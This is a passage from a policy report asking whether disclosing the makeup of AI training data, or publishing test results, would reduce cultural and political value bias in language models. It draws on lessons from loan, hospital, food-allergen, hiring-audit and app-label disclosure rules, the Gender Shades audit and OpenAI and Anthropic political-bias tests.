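The message about dollars also reduced the take-up of new loans by 11% over the next four months. It showed borrowers the total of fees they tend to consider one at a time. For example, someone who pays $45 every two weeks to renew a $300 loan has paid $270 after twelve weeks and still owes the $300.

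The dollar figure did better than the interest rate, which American law has long required lenders to disclose. A table of language shares is more like the interest rate, because it is a technical figure whose consequences readers have to work out themselves. The nearest equivalent of the dollar message, which nobody seems to have tested, might be a note beside a chatbot's advice on a family quarrel, stating that its answers on such questions are closer to American opinion than to Indonesian.

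Borrowers could also act on the message easily, by borrowing less, and the lenders did nothing to counteract it during the experiment. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) treats the lenders' inaction as a serious limit on the result, because lenders would have time to respond under a permanent law.

### Would users recognise a skewed dataset?

A few researchers have directly tested disclosures about training data. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments that Chen, Jang and Sundar ran with 769 people. They built 12 versions of a prototype AI system for recognising facial expressions and showed participants images from its training data.

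In the first experiment, most of the happy faces were white and most of the sad faces were Black. In the second, some participants saw only white faces in both categories. The third had equal numbers of Black and white participants, and each saw one of five sets:

- happy Black faces and sad white ones
- happy white faces and sad Black ones
- only white faces
- only Black faces
- a set in which race and emotion were unrelated

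The researchers then asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. In all three experiments, most people noticed no bias. They mostly became suspicious only when the system made biased mistakes, such as misreading Black people's expressions while reading white people's correctly. At that point they ignored the training data and judged the system by its mistakes. The published paper, *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), calls this a significant human cognitive limitation.

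A skew is much easier to notice in those photographs than in any public summary. Viewers can see at a glance that all the sad faces are Black, whereas readers of OpenAI's summary see the phrase "strong English coverage". But photographs of faces are very different from text about marriage, and a plain statement such as "0.3% Indonesian" might be easier to interpret than a grid of pictures.

The people a dataset leaves out may not raise the alarm. Black participants noticed the bias more than white participants did, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. They seem to have reacted more to an insulting pattern than to an absence. With value bias, the usual problem is absence. The Indonesian part of a corpus, for example, may contain nothing offensive but be very small.

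### Trust without improvement

Describing the training data can affect how people feel about a system even if it doesn't help them judge it. In an experiment with 597 people, reported in *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias*, Chen and Sundar (2024) varied what participants learned about the racial diversity of the training data and of the people who labelled it. Participants who saw signs of diversity in either the data or the labellers expected the system to be fairer and trusted it more. Chen and Sundar think people use a shortcut, assuming that a system is fair because a diverse group of contributors seems representative.

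A label can therefore raise trust without any change in bias, and even an accurate label could do so. In the earlier hypothetical pool of annotators, raising the Indonesian share to 40% hardly changed the model. The developer could truthfully advertise that share, and Indonesian users would have more confidence in a model that still told nearly all of them to take the job abroad.

An earlier experiment by Chen and Sundar, which showed 430 people training data with good or poor labels, suggests a limit to this effect. *Elon University's Chris Chen publishes research exploring algorithmic bias and trust in artificial intelligence* quotes Chen as finding labelling quality "very persuasive". Good labels made the data seem more credible, which raised trust in the system, but not when participants also saw the system make racially biased errors.

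That safeguard probably works less well for values. Anyone can see that a smiling woman isn't sad, but when a woman in Jakarta asks whether to move abroad against her parents' wishes, a biased answer looks like sensible advice. To notice a pattern, she would have to compare many answers with what people around her think. Until then, she would have no evidence of her own to weigh against a reassuring label.

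Flattering labels may raise trust too much, but warnings can also have an odd effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Bias on Adoption Through Trust*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2026) had 437 American adults read either an essay on gender bias in generative AI or a general essay about the technology. Participants then used a mock image generator to draw people in two occupations, such as surgeon and engineer. Half the participants saw only men, while the rest saw women in half the pictures.

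Among participants who felt that those around them approved of using AI, trust was lower with all-male pictures than with balanced ones only if they had not read the warning. The researchers had expected the warning to make biased pictures more damaging to trust. Perhaps those who had read it had already adjusted their expectations. A developer that openly admits a Western tilt might likewise face fewer complaints about it, which would weaken the pressure that disclosure was supposed to create.

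All of these experiments measured trust, perceived fairness or intentions. None had people choose between competing chatbots after reading about each one's training data. That is the decision that matters for a disclosure rule, and presumably the one California's lawmakers had in mind when they wrote their rule partly for consumers.

### Engineers with a datasheet

Expertise alone doesn't make people read disclosures. In a 2004 survey of 144 computer security professionals, cited by the Behavioural Insights Team, fewer than 11% in each region said they always read the privacy policies of websites they visited. They were reporting their own habits, so the true figures are probably lower.

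Professionals may pay more attention when a document bears on the task in front of them. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), Boyd studied whether engineers notice, analyse and act on socially important aspects of their work while preparing training data. In an experiment published in 2021, Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while solving a problem using a dataset with deliberate ethical flaws. Eleven of them also had a datasheet of the kind Gebru and colleagues designed. They opened and referred to it, and they raised ethical problems earlier and more often than the twelve without one.

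Boyd's study is the most direct evidence that a description of data can change what a reader notices. But the sample was small, and engineers may be more conscientious when talking to a researcher than when working to a deadline. The participants were also unusually well placed to use what they read, because the datasheet came with the data and they could still decide what to do with it. A developer's own staff are in a similar position before training begins. A company buying GPT-6 Astra gets a vague summary of data it can't see, and the model has already been trained.

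The European Commission hopes that downstream developers will act on the training data summaries, but there is little evidence of whether they do. A developer could easily deal with one supplier, but a developer comparing dozens of summaries would struggle with their length and number as much as any consumer, though it could pay someone to read them.

### What the US government asks for

The US government is a rare example of a large buyer with an official policy against ideological bias in AI. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", restricts agencies to language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, told them how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through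 Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) lists documents that agencies must request from every vendor, and others they may request if they need more.

| What the vendor supplies | Required or optional request | What it could reveal about a model's values |
|---|---|---|
| An acceptable use policy | Required | Which uses the developer forbids |
| A model, system or data card | Required | Possibly test scores and a summary of training |
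| Guides for users | Required | Very little |
| A way to report biased answers | Required | Nothing before purchase |
| Standing instructions to the model, and what its filters block | Optional | How it should handle contested questions |
| Results and methods of bias tests | Optional | Its measured political tilt |
| Any training or development outside the United States, by activity and country | Optional | Perhaps where some annotators work |
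| Changes made to comply with another government's rules | Optional | Possible foreign political influence |

Neither list mentions the mix of languages, the sources of the text or the backgrounds of annotators. A data card might cover some of this, but OMB lets vendors supply a model or system card instead, and notes that few vendors produce all three. So a buyer whose stated aim is to avoid biased models asks mainly about instructions, filters and test results. That seems sensible, given how weakly the makeup of data predicts a model's values.

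OMB also tells agencies to make these requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation, a power that consumers lack. But agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable, and open-source models they obtain for free are exempt, although agencies should still check them. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

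Many agencies buy from a reseller, or from a company that has built the model into its own product, rather than from the developer. OMB concedes that what these agencies can learn depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate. The sellers agree. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that a coalition of contractors told the government they generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's AI does. Both were trying to avoid liability, so they had reason to stress how little they control. But they are in roughly the same position as the Jakarta bank, and if large American contractors can't get detailed answers from developers, a single bank probably can't either.

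### How the requirement softened

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programmes used across the government, turned OMB's guidance into a standard contract clause and softened the clause with each draft. The June 2026 version required contractors to ensure that models were developed and monitored in line with the Unbiased AI Principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also exempted trade secrets from disclosure, and developers tend to describe their data mix as a trade secret.

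The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it drops a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most references to the principles. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias in the model's output. The government may run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend use of the model at any time.

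Contractors must still supply documentation and testing methods related to the principles on request, but Will (2026) notes in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that the clause no longer lists the principles. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, told Will that the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is, technically and contractually. By contrast, the Pentagon told its buyers on 20 October that compliance is mandatory and sent them templates for requesting the documents and writing the principles into contracts, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

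No public report seems to exist so far of an agency rejecting a model, or a developer changing one, because of these documents. The GSA clause is less than two months old, so it is early to expect any. Developers may also have quietly adjusted their models after the 2025 order, which would be hard to detect from outside.

A larger problem is that neither the order nor the clause specifies which population's views the government should use to judge neutrality. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people, and feared it could come to mean views that officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording still left some room for political abuse, though less than earlier drafts. Even a fair-minded official would probably judge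 neutrality by American politics. A developer could satisfy that official by moving its model to the centre of American opinion, without representing Indonesians any better.

Pressure from a buyer, if it works, is likely to move a model towards what that buyer considers normal. That would be fine for the Jakarta bank, but a developer that sells one model everywhere will presumably listen most to its largest customers, and few of those are Indonesian.

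The GSA clause does reward openness about data in one small way, though the reward is unrelated to bias. Contractors must normally pass requirements about foreign ownership and control down their supply chain. They don't have to for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training data as well as the code and the model itself. Models whose developers publish only the weights (the model's internal numbers) don't get this exemption. A foreign model such as Switzerland's Apertus 1.5 might benefit. A vague summary of the training data wouldn't qualify for the exemption, because developers must publish the datasets themselves.

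### Somewhere else to go

Even a buyer that reads and understands a disclosure will switch models only if a better one exists and is worth the trouble. A company that changes models has to rewrite its instructions, retest its product, retrain its staff and often get new security approvals.

Suppose the Jakarta bank already uses one model and is considering another. It would gain $1 million a year if the new one were closer to its customers' values, and lose $1 million if it were further away. With no information, switching is an even bet, with an expected gain of zero. Suppose a table of language shares raised the bank's chance of being right to 55%:

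expected gain = 0.55 × $1 million − 0.45 × $1 million = $100,000

Switching could easily cost more than that, so the bank would reasonably stay where it is. If a disclosure raised the chance to 80%, the expected gain would be $600,000, and many more banks would switch. These figures are invented, but they show that a buyer who ignores a weak disclosure isn't necessarily lazy or ignorant, because the disclosure may predict too little to justify switching.

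Buyers have more reason to act on a disclosure when they are choosing their first model or their contract is up for renewal, because switching then costs little or nothing extra. OMB's timing reflects this. It says agencies should add the new requirements to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

The bank may also find the alternatives much the same, since nearly all models lean Western and the big developers probably draw on the same public data. A user who learned that a chatbot's training text was 1% Indonesian might find that its rivals' figures were 0.8% and 1.3%, whereas a diner who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant window can usually find an A nearby.

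A buyer that can't find a better model can try to adapt the one it has. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter in July 2026 defending models with published weights, partly because they help customers avoid depending on a single provider. The bank could download such a model and train it further on Indonesian material, though the Indian models show that this often fails to change a model's values. It would be cheaper to give a commercial chatbot standing instructions to respect Indonesian family norms. Either way, the bank's customers might get better answers, but the bank would still be paying the same developer for the same model, and the developer would have no reason to change it for anyone else.

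## How do producers satisfy a disclosure rule without improving?

If buyers started comparing disclosures, a developer could respond by changing its model or by changing only what it publishes, which is usually cheaper. Producers in other fields have found at least five ways to do the latter. They choose whom to count, add the thing they have to disclose, claim that the rule doesn't cover them, report inaccurately, or publish something vague and hard to find. AI developers already publish vague summaries. Any account of how they might use the other four methods is a prediction.

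### Turning away the sickest patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing the death rates of heart-bypass patients at each hospital, and in 1992 it added rates for each surgeon. Pennsylvania started publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of frailty that no database contains.

Suppose a hospital operates on 80 patients with a 2% risk of dying and 20 with a 10% risk. Its expected death rate is 3.6%. If it turns away the 20 high-risk patients, the expected rate falls to 2%, though its surgeons are no better. Adjusting the rate for patients' risk removes all of this gain only if the adjustment is perfect.

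In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this effect in the records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends elsewhere, and measured how ill patients were by their hospital spending in the previous year. They used heart-attack patients as a check, because hospitals can't easily choose which emergencies to admit.

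| Average hospital spending in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart-attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart-attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

Bypass patients in the two states became healthier, while heart-attack patients did not. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated that illness among bypass patients fell by about 4% to 5%. In a survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

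The death rate of bypass patients in the two states fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. Earlier studies, which looked only at people who had the operation, had credited such falls to better care. But among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the first few years. They also found one benefit, that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, and said the long-run effects could be better.

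The closest AI parallel to turning away a patient would be to stop supporting a language. If developers had to publish the number of annotators for every language they officially support, the easiest way for a developer with no Kashubian annotators to avoid reporting a zero would be to take Kashubian off the list.

A developer could also choose which text to count. Suppose it collects text that is 97% English and 3% Indonesian, and its quality filter keeps 40% of the English but only 10% of the Indonesian. The model then trains on text that is about 0.8% Indonesian, but the developer can truthfully report that it collected 3%. It could also report the number of languages instead of the amount of text in each, so a corpus with a single page in each of 500 languages could truthfully be described as covering 500 languages.

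### Adding sesame to the bread

Since January 2023, American food labels have had to list sesame as a major allergen. A bakery that makes sesame and plain buns on the same line can't easily keep stray seeds out of the plain ones. A "may contain sesame" warning doesn't protect the bakery if its cleaning is inadequate, and recalls are expensive. But it can comply by adding a little sesame flour to the plain buns and listing the ingredient. Some bakers decided this was the only way to obey the law, according to Michigan Public (2023).

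*Unintended Consequences of Allergen Food Labeling* (Kalaitzandonakes, Ridley and Endres, 2025) tracked the ingredients of American foods from 2017 to 2024 using a government database. More than 95% of the products that contained sesame at any point in that period contained it throughout. Among the rest, 240 added sesame and 182 removed it. Over half of the additions came in 2023, the year the sesame labeling law took effect.

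Breads and buns made up nearly 70% of the additions and 30% of the removals. That means roughly 165 bread products gained sesame and 55 lost it, while about 75 other foods gained it and 125 lost it. The study has no comparison group, but the pattern suggests that the rule backfired mainly for products where keeping sesame out was hardest.

FDA commissioner Califf (2023), in *An Update on Sesame Allergen Labeling on Food Packages*, wrote that the agency did not support producers adding sesame to foods and labelling it. But iNFOnews.ca's *Sesame is being newly added to some foods* reports that the FDA denied a petition to stop the practice because it is legal. Bakers have asked for a threshold below which traces wouldn't count. The FDA held public meetings about allergen thresholds in February 2026, according to Food Safety Magazine.

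An AI developer that had to publish language shares could raise them just as easily. Suppose its corpus has 1 trillion tokens, of which 5 billion, or 0.5%, are Indonesian. If it machine-translates 15 billion tokens of English into Indonesian and adds the result, the corpus becomes about 2% Indonesian, but no Indonesian wrote any of the new text. Adding Indonesian spam and product listings would also raise the figure. OpenAI already generates text in languages where material is scarce, presumably to make its models more fluent, so the method is available. The claim that a developer would use it to improve a published figure is a prediction.

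Developers could take a similar shortcut with annotators. A developer could replace half of its American annotators with Indonesians and keep the same guidelines. If those guidelines treat moving abroad as the user's own decision, new annotators who follow them will rate answers about leaving elderly parents behind much as the Americans did. Those who don't follow them may fail the quality checks. If the company also screened recruits for agreement with its own researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, it could hire in 50 countries and still end up with annotators who mostly share its researchers' opinions.

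Translated text might improve the model's grammar, and Indonesian annotators would notice phrases that no Indonesian would use. But the published figures would make the change in the model's values look much larger than it was.

### "The law doesn't apply to us"

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotion. They must pay for an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

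A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether any of these applies. Two companies could use the same software, and only one would have to publish an audit.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

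Many of the employers that disclosed nothing may have been following the law. An outsider can't tell an employer that doesn't use automated hiring tools from one that uses them and stays silent, so nobody can calculate how many broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

The audits that employers posted looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools, if not most, have ratios below 0.8. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer posted a report with low ratios and later took it down. Posting a bad result may be riskier than not posting, because the result could help a plaintiff in a discrimination case, while the fine for not posting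 is at most about $547,500 a year.

Employers also have some choice over what goes into an audit. They can omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they can exclude some past periods if they disclose the exclusion. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find and concluded that many of the tools could fall below 0.8 after accounting for applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data.

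A rule about annotators would lead to similar arguments over definitions. If it covered "people who rate model answers", a developer could have an AI model rate the answers, using instructions written by a dozen employees, and report that it had no annotators. The developer could also buy a finished set of ratings and report it as a licensed dataset. The European form already allows something close to both practices.

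Developers might use AI raters simply because they are fast and cheap, so an empty table of annotators would not prove evasion. But as in New York, a reader couldn't tell whether the developer had nothing to disclose or had moved its most influential data into a category that requires only a general description.

### Wrong labels on apps

App stores provide another example of a convenient category. Google requires app developers to declare which data they share with third parties, but its guidelines exempt transfers to a "service provider", as *The Medium is the Message* (2024) points out. Much of the problem with app labels, however, is simply that they are inaccurate.

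Apple introduced privacy labels in December 2020. Developers fill them in to show what data an app collects and why, and Apple has said that it does not verify them. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with the data each app sent over the internet when run. It found errors in 3,423 labels, or 67%, and nearly all of those labels left something out. The sample favoured apps that handle sensitive data or whose labels already disagreed with their privacy policies, so the rate for all apps may be lower.

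Developers have a motive to under-report. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites research showing that demand for an app falls when its label lists sensitive data. But many of the errors seem to come from ignorance. Apps often contain advertising or analytics code from other companies. Xiao and colleagues checked the guides that 18 of these companies provide for filling in the label, and found 14 incomplete, wrong or vague. Flurry's code collected precise locations in 76 apps, but its guide had no instruction to declare this.

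*PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's version of the label with the privacy policies of 7,770 popular games and found that the two were inconsistent in about 53% of cases. The researchers also searched the games' code for potential access to sensitive data. The long policies disclosed 67% of that access, while the short labels meant for ordinary users disclosed only 36%.

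*Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) reports that more than 90% of 6,051 Android apps had at least one mismatch between label and policy. Misreadings could account for much of that figure, because a language model read the policies and the comparison covers 28 entries per app. If the model misread 5% of the entries at random, about 76% of apps would show a mismatch even if every developer had been consistent. The finding that about a third of individual disclosures disagreed is more reliable.

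AI developers could make similar mistakes. They buy ratings from vendors, who may use subcontractors, and they download text that other people have sorted by language. If a vendor wrongly said that its raters lived in Indonesia, a developer might repeat the claim without checking. The resulting table would mislead the Jakarta bank even if no one meant to deceive it. The error would also be harder to catch than a false app label, which researchers can check by monitoring what the app transmits.

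### Vague, reused and hard to find

Vague wording carries less legal risk than a wrong figure because it is hard to prove false. "We may share your information" is true whether a company shares nothing or everything. Khatun and Bello found such sentences so often that they needed a rule for interpreting them, and chose to treat them as covering every type of data an app collects.

Reusing one policy for many products has a similar effect. The 7,770 games that Silva and colleagues studied had only 3,400 different privacy policies, and 21 of these policies each covered more than 20 games. A player reading one of them can't tell which practices apply to a particular game. In 50 apps that the researchers checked by hand, 38% of the links to a policy led to another page first. In New York, the students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages per employer and often still failed to find the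 documents, which employers had placed in footers, menus and FAQs.

Some of the European summaries of training data have the same faults, though this doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide anything. While few people care about the figures, producers will probably satisfy a disclosure rule mainly by being vague. New York's surgeons turned patients away because a few deaths could ruin their reputations. No AI company's reputation depends on its share of Indonesian text, so none has much reason to pad that share with translations. If a rule made government contracts depend on language shares, companies would have a reason to pad them.

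### Does an empty disclosure still leave a useful record?

Defenders of disclosure rules can reply that even a poor disclosure gives regulators, courts and rivals a statement to check against the facts. In one of several such cases, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Snapchat in 2014 of deceiving its users, partly because it claimed in its privacy policy not to track their location while its Android app transmitted that data. Snapchat settled and agreed to 20 years of independent privacy monitoring.

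Coca-Cola sold a "Pomegranate Blueberry" juice blend that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice and 0.2% blueberry juice. In 2014, the US Supreme Court ruled in *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* that POM, a rival that sells pomegranate juice, could sue over the label even though the FDA also regulated it. A jury later found for Coca-Cola. The label is a fairly close parallel to listing languages by name, so the case suggests that a rival could sue over such a list but might not win.

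Regulators can't always get producers to change their labels, either. *Bakery that makes Sara Lee and Entenmann’s pushes back on FDA* (2024) describes an FDA warning to Bimbo Bakeries USA about labels that listed sesame or tree nuts in products without them. Bimbo refused to change its sesame labels. According to Food Safety Magazine, the company said that some of its plants add sesame and others don't, and that it wanted the same label on every product with the same name.

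In New York, published audits let the state comptroller's auditors check the regulator's work, which they could not have done for employers that posted nothing. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 audits and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

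A record is most useful in court when it is specific, so a company's lawyers have a reason to keep it general. A regulator would struggle to disprove OpenAI's claim of "strong English coverage", but an auditor with access to the data could check a claim that 2% of the pretraining tokens were Indonesian text written by people. So far, the European Commission has written to developers that published no summary at all, which is much easier to prove than that a summary is misleading.

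Even a specific record would expose only some of these methods. An auditor could catch a false count, but a developer would be telling the truth if it reported its corpus before filtering and said so, or if it padded its Indonesian text with translations under a rule that treats all Indonesian text alike. Similarly, the FDA could object when Bimbo listed sesame that wasn't in the bread, but it had no legal grounds to stop bakers from adding it.

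## Would publishing test results work better than describing the data?

Output disclosure means publishing how a model behaves on stated tests, while input disclosure covers what went into the model, such as its text and annotators. The main attraction of output disclosure is that a developer who doubles the Indonesian share of its corpus with text machine-translated from English won't raise the model's test score unless the model's answers change.

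Fewer things also have to go right for publishing test results to work. A table of languages reduces value bias only if the languages predict the model's values and adding text corrects them. A good test measures the bias directly, so a developer can see whether a correction worked. In the earlier invented example, five conditions each had a 70% chance of being met. If the two about prediction and correction were certain, the chance of success would rise from 17% to 34%. No real test makes them certain, because survey scores are unstable and only loosely match a model's everyday replies.

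### Gender Shades

The best evidence that published test results can change AI products comes from software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2017, for a project called Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++.

Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* puts the products' overall accuracy at 87.9% for IBM, 90% for Face++ and 93.7% for Microsoft. But all three were about 99% accurate on light-skinned men and far less accurate on darker-skinned women, according to The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology*.

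Buolamwini and Gebru could see this because they built their own test set from photographs of members of parliament, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% were darker-skinned. Other collections had far fewer darker-skinned faces. If darker-skinned women made up 3% of a test set, a 35% error rate on them would add only about one percentage point to the overall error rate.

They sent their paper to the companies in December 2017 and published it, with the companies' names, in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test that August and added two companies that Gender Shades had not covered, Amazon and the smaller Kairos.

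| Company | Named by Gender Shades | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, with IBM taking 66 days. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women and least for light-skinned men, because the products already made few errors on those men. Overall error also fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the companies did not improve results for one group at the expense of the rest.

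The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks in the table. Nobody tested them in 2017, so they may have improved too, from an even worse start. Buolamwini and Gebru also chose the three original companies partly for their market position, and large companies update their products regularly anyway. Still, the biggest gains were in the group the audit highlighted, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so publication very likely had some effect. Kairos knew about the study and responded to it publicly, but its error rate was still high, so being named may matter more than knowing about the problem.

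The improvement may also have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly tested them. It suggests that audits may encourage companies to fix only what auditors measure. A US government study tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

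*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes a similar case at Twitter, which used an algorithm to crop pictures for its timeline. Outside researchers and Twitter's staff found that it favoured white faces. Twitter acknowledged the problem and stopped using the algorithm for most previews.

### Why this was easier than values

Gender Shades shared nearly every feature of successful disclosure rules in other fields. It gave each company an error rate that anyone could compare with its rivals'. People agreed that lower was better, because nobody wanted software that misclassified a third of darker-skinned women. The companies could reduce the errors, and they were competing for the same customers. If Microsoft had fixed its product and IBM had not, IBM would have had to explain why to buyers.

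The harm was also easy to understand. The photographs of Rwandan members of parliament had correct labels, at least by the study's two categories, and the software often got them wrong. A description of the training data would have been much less embarrassing. If IBM had published only the percentage of its training photographs that showed darker-skinned women, it could have argued that the percentage was high enough.

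Questions about divorce or immigration have no correct label, so developers have tested something narrower than whether a model's values are right.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes the company's test, which has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative wording. For the Mexican border, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged versions contain complaints of racism or invasion.

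OpenAI's GPT-5 then grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The final score runs from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI found about 30% less bias in GPT-5. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the models' answers more than conservative ones did. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

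OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure understates how often bias appears in political ones. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, policy or social issues. If the share were similar for ChatGPT, 0.01% of all responses would be about one in 575 political ones, which is still low.

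Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published a month after OpenAI's test, describes a test that compares a model's answers to opposite requests. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, such as one request to defend the Democrats' healthcare policy and another to defend the Republicans'. A model scores badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

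| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its developer's standing instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

The last column matters because Anthropic found that standing instructions can noticeably change a model's score, and Claude's include one to be even-handed. GPT-5 might have done better with the instructions that ChatGPT users get. To its credit, Anthropic published a table in which two rivals outscored its own models, and it released the prompts so others could repeat the test.

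Anthropic checked whether the choice of grader mattered. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the individual judgments, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But this agreement doesn't prove that the models are right, because if both lean the same way, they may approve an answer that a conservative reader would find slanted. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models.

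### Have published scores changed any models?

Claude's even-handedness scores have risen since 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of political requests, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5. With 1,350 pairs, chance would move such scores by about one point either way, so the improvement is probably real. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

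Anthropic traced the gain in Mythos 5.1 to requests for funny stories that argue for a political position and requests to convince the user of one. Its engineers could not have learned anything this specific from a table of languages. But this doesn't show that publishing the score caused the improvement. Anthropic runs these evaluations before every launch and could have acted on the results without publishing them.

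A better test of publication would be how Meta and OpenAI responded after Anthropic, a rival, published low scores for their models. Neither company seems to have linked any later change to Anthropic's table. OpenAI had already announced that it was working on political objectivity, so even a clear improvement in its models would be hard to attribute to the published scores.

The same is true of tests of cultural values. Independent researchers published several in 2026, including the ones on moral dilemmas and on answers for Arab users, but no developer seems to have announced a change in response. Nor does anyone seem to have named a few products, waited several months and tested them again, as Raji and Buolamwini did. That fairly inexpensive experiment would show whether developers respond to published evidence of cultural bias as they did to published errors in facial analysis.

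### Neutral by whose standards?

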